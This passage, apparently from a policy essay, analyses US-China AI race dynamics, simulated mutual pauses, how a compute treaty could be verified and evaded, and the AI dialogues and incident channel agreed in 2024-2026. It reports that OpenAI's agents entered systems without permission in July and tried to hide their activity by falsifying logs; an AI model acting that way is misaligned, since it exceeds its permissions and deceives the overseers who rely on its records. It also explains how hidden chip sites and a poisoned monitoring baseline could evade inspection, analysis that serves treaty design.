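If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, a mutual pause becomes possible when a disaster would do roughly half as much harm. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

The middle column is a stag hunt, and it covers a wide range. In an earlier example, a government valued its own victory at 10, its rival's at −10 and a disaster at −90. The disaster is 80 points below defeat, and defeat is 20 points below victory, so C is 80/20, or 4. That government would pause if it trusted its rival to pause, and race if it did not.

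When one state is ahead, there can be a fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both pause. It has little to gain by racing, so once C exceeds 1.35 it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing against a leader that pauses, and it pauses only when C exceeds 3.56. Between these two values of C, the leader takes every precaution but still faces a catastrophe risk of about 6 percent, all of it from the laggard.

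Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards a pause because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it is proven safe, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since November 2023. But the two governments must decide whether to pause, and their record is mixed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a January 2025 American order revoked the 2023 order on AI safety that Roussel and colleagues count as evidence of movement towards a pause.

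### What a pause buys, and whether victory ends the danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulates pauses of different lengths in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). In the simulation, two countries start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and develop it until it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes the leader 18 months. The follower starts six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Safety research continues throughout and makes every later system less dangerous.

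Several inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a 75 percent chance that the leader's own development ends in catastrophe if nobody slows it. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, so the differences between the results matter more than any single result.

| Course of action | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both countries develop to the end |
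|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | |

In the middle column, a one-year mutual pause is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone, but a mutual pause can last longer. The follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months, whereas if both countries pause, they can wait two or three years and learn more about safety.

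The middle column assumes that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless, for instance through a defensive intervention. The right-hand column assumes that the follower keeps developing its AI, having learned about safety at half the leader's rate. The leader can then pause, finish first and keep control of its own AI, but the world still faces a 94 percent risk. Even a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79 percent risk, because the follower eventually resumes and goes through the dangerous stage itself.

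Whether either country can win the race safely depends on this assumption. The middle column holds only if the winner can stop its rival's programme or the rival consents to stopping. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage should therefore expect something closer to the right-hand column, where winning protects nobody.

In that case, the leader can best protect itself by helping the follower learn about safety. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would be 62 percent instead of 94. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47 percent. Giving away safety research would therefore protect the leader far more than the pause alone. This supports Danzig's advice to help opponents avoid accidents.

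When a country slows down alone, the risk also depends on how it does so. In the simulation, if the follower keeps racing and the danger ends when the first country finishes, a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to catch up. A rule that holds capability research to 5 percent of computing power and gives 25 percent to safety from the start lowers the risk to 41 percent.

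### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. The leader has 12 months to do so if the breach comes at the start of the pause. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, so the follower has more computing power if it resumes later. The leader has 8.6 months if the breach comes after one year and 5.7 months if it comes after two, even though the gap between the two countries' declared AI has not changed.

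Gan adds a game to work out when this ends the agreement. A country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a mutual race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both go back to racing and get 1. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so a p of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. The less time there is to catch cheating, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it won't accept monitoring whose burden exceeds that.

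| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. This limit is sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. Writing equal safety research into the agreement would extend the limit to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

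Equal rivals have the most trouble keeping a pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind, and no agreement would be worth the standard cost of monitoring it. China's shortage of advanced chips therefore makes a pause easier to keep. This is an argument for export controls that does not depend on winning a race, although the controls may make China less willing to sign an agreement.

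In one respect, the example makes an agreement look easier to reach than it would be. A 32 percent chance of detection deters a government that weighs the average result, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time, and few defence ministries would accept a treaty with those odds. To cut the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent, each country would have to give up about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

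In another respect the example is harsh, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating would help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead while it lasted, for example to attack.

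### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide inspectors' work into tracking new AI chips, watching the chips countries have declared, and finding the ones they have hidden.

New chips are the easiest to track because they have so few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from a few factories to a registered data centre. Capping chip production could also remove the time limit on a pause in Gan's model, which exists only because computing power keeps growing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would impose such a cap.

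For declared chips, cutting the power is the surest method and the simplest to check. But the same chips also serve hospitals, banks and millions of other customers, so governments would want to permit ordinary use and forbid only the training of stronger models. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips so that they can distinguish training from the use of existing models.
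- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a chip draws and caught nearly all hidden training within seconds.

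Kimpson's result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a small model. The monitor also needs a recording of only permitted work for comparison. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can later miss the same activity.

Hidden chips are the weak point of a mutual pause. Satellites can usually find a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, which uses 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site can also do more to disguise it.

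How much this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, a reasonable assumption for training, hidden sites would reach the lowest and highest of these limits in the times below.

| Chips at the hidden site | Chance of finding it | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
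|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good, but not certain if disguised | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Good, unless disguised | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 9.5 months | About 800 years |

Under the loosest limit, a country would need a very large secret site to break the agreement in time to matter, but under the strictest it could do so in a month with a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer calculations each year to build an equally capable model, which pushes governments towards strict limits.

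A very large secret site is possible. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's some 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would account for most of the rest but leave around a million unexplained.

Inspectors would also struggle to detect research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training on monitored chips for forbidden new methods, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out progress in secret data centres. A better algorithm discovered there would make every hidden chip more useful.

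A limit on training would do even less to slow the military use of existing AI. If Scharre is right that the American armed forces are five to ten years behind the laboratories, they could spend a two-year pause fielding drones and planning software based on models they already have. The pause would reduce the danger from superintelligence but leave most of the danger of accidents and rapid escalation.

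Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for checking or controlling AI chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include chips that count their own calculations and mathematical proofs of what an operator has trained. Chips with built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A pause in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors, cameras, electricity meters and the power switch. Ansari also argues that, as in nuclear inspections, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if the hardware couldn't prevent it.

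### The calls to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate how fast they develop AI, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

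American companies could take the first step and much of the second without China. Both would make American AI safer, but if Chinese laboratories kept going, the United States would be a leader that slows down alone. The third step is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest to carry out because no company can commit its own government, let alone a foreign one.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, is a more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, train models only in audited facilities, and make its research transparent.

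On paper the pause asks the same of both countries, but it would be harder on China if China were still behind. A pause freezes the gap, so China would have to accept second place for five years while opening its data centres to foreigners. It would also have to believe that Americans want a pause for safety and not to preserve their lead, which Amodei's own hope in 2024 for an "eternal 1991" makes harder to believe.

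China's expectations about losing would also affect how long it kept to an agreement. The game assumes that each country would get half the control over the outcome in an open race. If both expected the United States to get 60 percent, China would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the limit on a pause would fall from 18.9 months to 2.9. American officials who insist that China can never catch up are therefore making a pause harder to negotiate. Guaranteeing China a share in whatever the eventual winner builds would make one easier to negotiate.

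Five years is also more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips, or both.

### Third countries, disputed risks and lost benefits

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Few of them could take advantage of a pause soon, because they depend on the same few chip factories. Smaller or unidentified companies outside China own about 3.4 million advanced AI chips, but these are spread over many owners. Over time, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, more countries become able to exceed the limit, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players. Ansari warns that chip production will not stay this concentrated for long. The concentration would make an agreement enforceable, and China is helping to end it by developing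 its own chip industry.

People who think AI is fairly safe have less reason to pause. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, the first threshold for equal states rises from C = 1.59 to 2.93. The government in the earlier example, with C at 4, would still join a pause if it trusted its rival. But the model ties speed to danger, so a less dangerous race also brings a smaller advantage. The model therefore leaves out people who believe that racing is both much faster and nearly safe, and they would reject a pause.

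Great danger can undermine an agreement as well. Each country complies only if it believes the other would resume racing after a breach. If both governments accepted the simulation's risk of 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably ruin both. Its threat to race would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 28 percent instead, the threat would be credible from the start, but the pause would be worth so little that neither side would pay for the monitoring for more than a few days.

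The last objection is that a pause delays cures, cheaper energy and economic growth. Companies could still sell their existing models, and would have more computing power for customers because they would use less for research. But they would lose the benefits better models might have brought, and Roussel and colleagues leave this loss out of their model.

The simulation suggests that the loss from delaying AI matters more as a pause gets longer. If the first country to finish ends the danger, the first year of a mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by 53 percentage points, the second by 20, the third by about 5 and the fourth by 0.8. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the fourth year would save about 65 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the fourth year would still be worth the delay unless the postponed AI could have prevented nearly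 all of those deaths. A fifth year probably would not be worthwhile, at least for people who count only those alive today. Anyone who puts the original danger at a tenth of Gan's figure would want to end the pause much sooner.

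## What Washington and Beijing agreed between 2024 and 2026

Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for warnings about accidents, and a spoken understanding that people should stay involved in major military operations. Neither government has agreed to pause AI development or to limit its military use of AI, and both could keep every promise they have made without slowing down.

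### A sentence about nuclear weapons, and the unofficial talks behind it

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. No second round followed before Joe Biden left office. But when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes these words from the White House's account.

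The promise covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings and advice on which a president would base that decision, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance. It was also easy to make, because a government that let software launch its missiles would endanger itself whatever its rival did. It would be harder to make for a government so afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike that it wanted retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that purpose in the 1980s, but by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

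Even this sentence was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" between experts from the two countries, said Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track Two. One series had held 11 rounds in a little over five years by January 2025, the head of its American delegation said at Brookings (2025). The participants found early on that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary.

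Shanahan took part in talks of this kind, so he may overrate them. But Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave KPBS an example. China broke off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then negotiated through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Some participants now say the Trump administration pays less attention to unofficial meetings than earlier administrations did.

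### The summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

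After the summit, the White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

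The Chinese government emphasized different points in its account. It said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". According to CBS News, China's foreign ministry also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

### The meetings of November 2026

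On 2 and 3 November, American and Chinese officers held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group in Washington. A spokesperson for China's defence ministry told Global Times (2026) that they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The spokesperson did not mention AI or the memorandum.

About a week later, Bessent announced the AI dialogue again while speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs some of the unofficial talks. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They were still setting up the incident channel.

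An exchange of testing methods could protect the United States more than the channel would. In Gan's simulation of a pause, the leader was much safer when the follower learned about safety quickly. But Washington would have to share something of value, and Trump had said in September that he did not want to open American AI to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The same day, they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

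### Two accounts of Shenzhen

American and Chinese accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI differ. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi believe "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

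| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Status | An agreement between the presidents | Something Xi told Trump |
| Subject | Military decisions, and "major" operations in particular | AI in general |
| Rule | A human takes part | AI stays under human control |
| What it leaves open | What is "major", and how much a human must do | Which humans, and what counts as control |

Bessent's first rule can't be meant literally, because ships' guns already fire on incoming missiles by themselves and neither navy is likely to switch that function off. His second rule therefore probably matters more, but an army could follow it and still do nearly everything that makes autonomous weapons dangerous. For example, a general could order an attack and then release a thousand drones that choose their own targets. The rule also doesn't clearly cover a patrol drone that mistakes a stray aircraft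 for an attacker and shoots, because nobody would have launched a major operation, even if the shot led to one.

The Chinese wording is broader but vaguer. In 2018 Chinese diplomats defined autonomous weapons as weapons that nobody can stop, so by their standard a swarm that people can switch off might count as under human control. Lonergan also notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to peace. "Human control" could therefore include control over what AI tells Chinese citizens.

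Both versions seem to rule out a machine that starts a war on its own, but neither government had shown any sign of wanting one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was more worried about officers who remain formally in charge. He told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, which would increase that pressure.

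On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The White House had not answered a request for more detail, according to Frudd. The understanding may still help inside each government, because an officer who wants to keep people in a decision can now cite the president. The Pentagon's overdue update of its directive on autonomous weapons will be an early sign of whether anyone there took the understanding as an instruction.

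### What the incident channel would have to settle

The channel is the most concrete of the new measures, but the governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more and earlier warnings, but many would concern trivial intrusions. Under Chan's, the governments might not use the channel until after serious harm had occurred.

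The channel might also cover deliberate misuse. Bessent has said the talks could deal with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers misuse by such groups the most promising place to start. That makes sense because neither government has to admit a fault of its own.

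It is less clear which officials would handle a military accident. If two drone boats collided, the officers in the crisis working group would presumably handle it. But if a Pentagon AI agent broke into a Chinese command network, the accident would concern both groups of officials, and Beijing would need to know in advance which group would call. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

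Governments can only pass on what they know, so companies would have to report to them first. China already requires this for serious cyber-security incidents. A 2025 California law gave AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in danger. Fifteen days would be far too slow in a crisis, and a report to California does not automatically reach the officials who would have to call Beijing. Triolo thought both countries would need national reporting systems and a threshold for notifying each other, probably with technical staff assigned to the work.

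Even a strict deadline would not help if it started only when a company knew it was responsible. OpenAI took nine days to establish that in July. Its agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The rules would therefore have to let the victim ask whether the other side recognises the attack, and allow an early message that admits uncertainty, although even an honest message of this kind could sound evasive.

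The need for secrecy could also make a warning harder to believe. A full account of how an agent broke into a network would show the rival what American AI can do and how to repeat the attack. The sender could instead share only the time, the systems affected and a way to stop the agent. But the less it reveals, the harder it is for the receiver to believe that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered one could also blame a runaway agent. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

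In a crisis, the other side also has to answer the phone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, based partly on the talks about safety at sea that the two armed forces have held since 1998. Officials who meet every year are more likely to answer a call. But China suspended those talks too after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022.

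### Why these measures are not arms control

Lonergan calls the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand and talk to each other. They might lower the chance that an accident or a misunderstanding leads to war. Arms control limits what states may build or use, and she argues that these measures do not qualify because they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and nobody can verify or enforce them.

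Measures this modest can still work. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea by cutting across each other's paths and aiming their guns, and aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. On 25 May 1972, one day before they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two governments signed an agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas.

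The agreement restricted how captains used their ships but did not remove any ships. It required captains to stay far enough from the other side's ships to avoid collisions, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. The navies exchanged complaints and information through the naval attachés at their embassies and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

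In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the drop, but relations were poor again by the time Lehman spoke. The agreement did not prevent every deliberate collision. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow claimed.

The agreement worked largely because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and neither gained from one. The rules also covered things a captain could see and photograph, such as the direction of a gun. A captain who broke them could expect the same treatment the next day. Naval officers discussed complaints with one another in private, which made it easier to admit a mistake.

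Like the 1972 agreement, the new AI measures rest on a common interest in avoiding accidents, but they lack most of its other advantages. A sailor can see which ship hit his, but the victim of an AI agent may not know whose agent it was. The people who would have to admit the mistake may work for a private company, whose investors and lawyers could discourage them from doing so. The 1972 agreement was also formally binding, unlike anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI.

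The closest modern equivalent would be rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examines confidence-building measures for such craft in the Indo-Pacific and warns that most armed forces have little experience operating them. Governments could, for example, agree to keep armed drones a minimum distance from crewed ships. A captain could check the distance with radar, without seeing the drone's software.

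### What talking can change

Talking can help in a stag hunt by changing what each side expects the other to do. In the earlier example where the cost of disaster, C, was 80, a state did better to hold back if it saw more than a 25 percent chance that its rival would do the same. If a dialogue raised the state's estimate of that chance from 15 to 35 percent, its best choice would change from racing to holding back.

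A promise alone may not raise the estimate. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts, a player wants its rival to hold back whatever the player itself plans to do. That is true here, because even a state that races gets −6 if its rival holds back and −24 if the rival races too. It would therefore promise restraint even if it meant to race, and a sensible rival would ignore the promise. People seem more trusting than this. In an experiment published in 2000, Gary Charness found that players cooperated much more often when one of them could announce a plan before choosing, though only small sums of money were at stake.

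Governments would probably need better evidence than an announcement, and the incident channel could provide some if they used it honestly. A government that promptly reported an embarrassing accident its rival had not noticed would give the rival a reason to believe its next message, because admitting such an accident is much harder than issuing a summit statement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. With C at 40, a state whose rival holds back gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Its choice would change only if racing brought a penalty or a smaller prize. If the game were repeated, the threat of a renewed race could serve as the penalty, but only if each state could see whether the other had slowed down. The agreements since 2024 give neither government a way to check this.

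They could still make a race less harmful. If the channel cut the chance of disaster in a mutual race from 30 to 25 percent, each state's average payoff at C = 40 would rise from −12 to −10, and neither would have to trust the other or slow down.

A very successful safety measure could also make a race more likely. At C = 80, halving every chance of disaster gives the same payoffs as at C = 40, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that were going to race anyway would average −12 instead of −24, but two that would have held back would now have a reason to race. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have made a similar objection to crisis hotlines, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver. This risk-compensation argument is weak here because the danger would have to fall by more than three-eighths before the game became a prisoner's dilemma,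 and a warning channel is unlikely to reduce it that much.

The United States and China may be playing a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma at once. Each would probably rather keep people in charge of its weapons if the other did too, because an accidental war would hurt both, but might automate if it expected its rival to. This makes the decision to automate weapons a stag hunt, and the Shenzhen understanding at least addresses the right problem. The contest for the lead in AI looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least to a president who believes that whoever wins it "wins". So Bessent had a point when he told CNBC that human control had "nothing to do with competition". But the two games are connected, because a government that fears losing its lead is more likely to suspect its rival of automating in secret.

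### Each side suspects the other's caution

Chinese officials have reasons to doubt American talk of safety. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the weeks before the September summit, Beijing accused the United States of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI back, and American AI companies' call for a worldwide slowdown "did not go over well in China", KPBS reports. A slowdown would leave the United States ahead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

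Trump suspects the Chinese of the same thing. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", he said after the September summit, when he refused to slow down. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. After the trip he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may see no contradiction, since he could accept rules that he and Xi write themselves. But China's foreign ministry repeated in September that it wants the United Nations to have a central role.

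American talk about AI safety is at least partly sincere. American AI agents caused the worst known accidents of 2026, and American laboratories stopped some of their work afterwards. But the chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and the same administration is responsible for both the controls and the dialogue. Chinese officials therefore have trouble telling whether an American proposal would reduce a shared risk or protect the American lead, and some proposals would do both.

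Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, he said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Shanahan is somewhat more hopeful. In the unofficial talks, he has recently begun to hear Chinese participants admit that their country is behind in some areas of AI and say that the subject is too important not to discuss.
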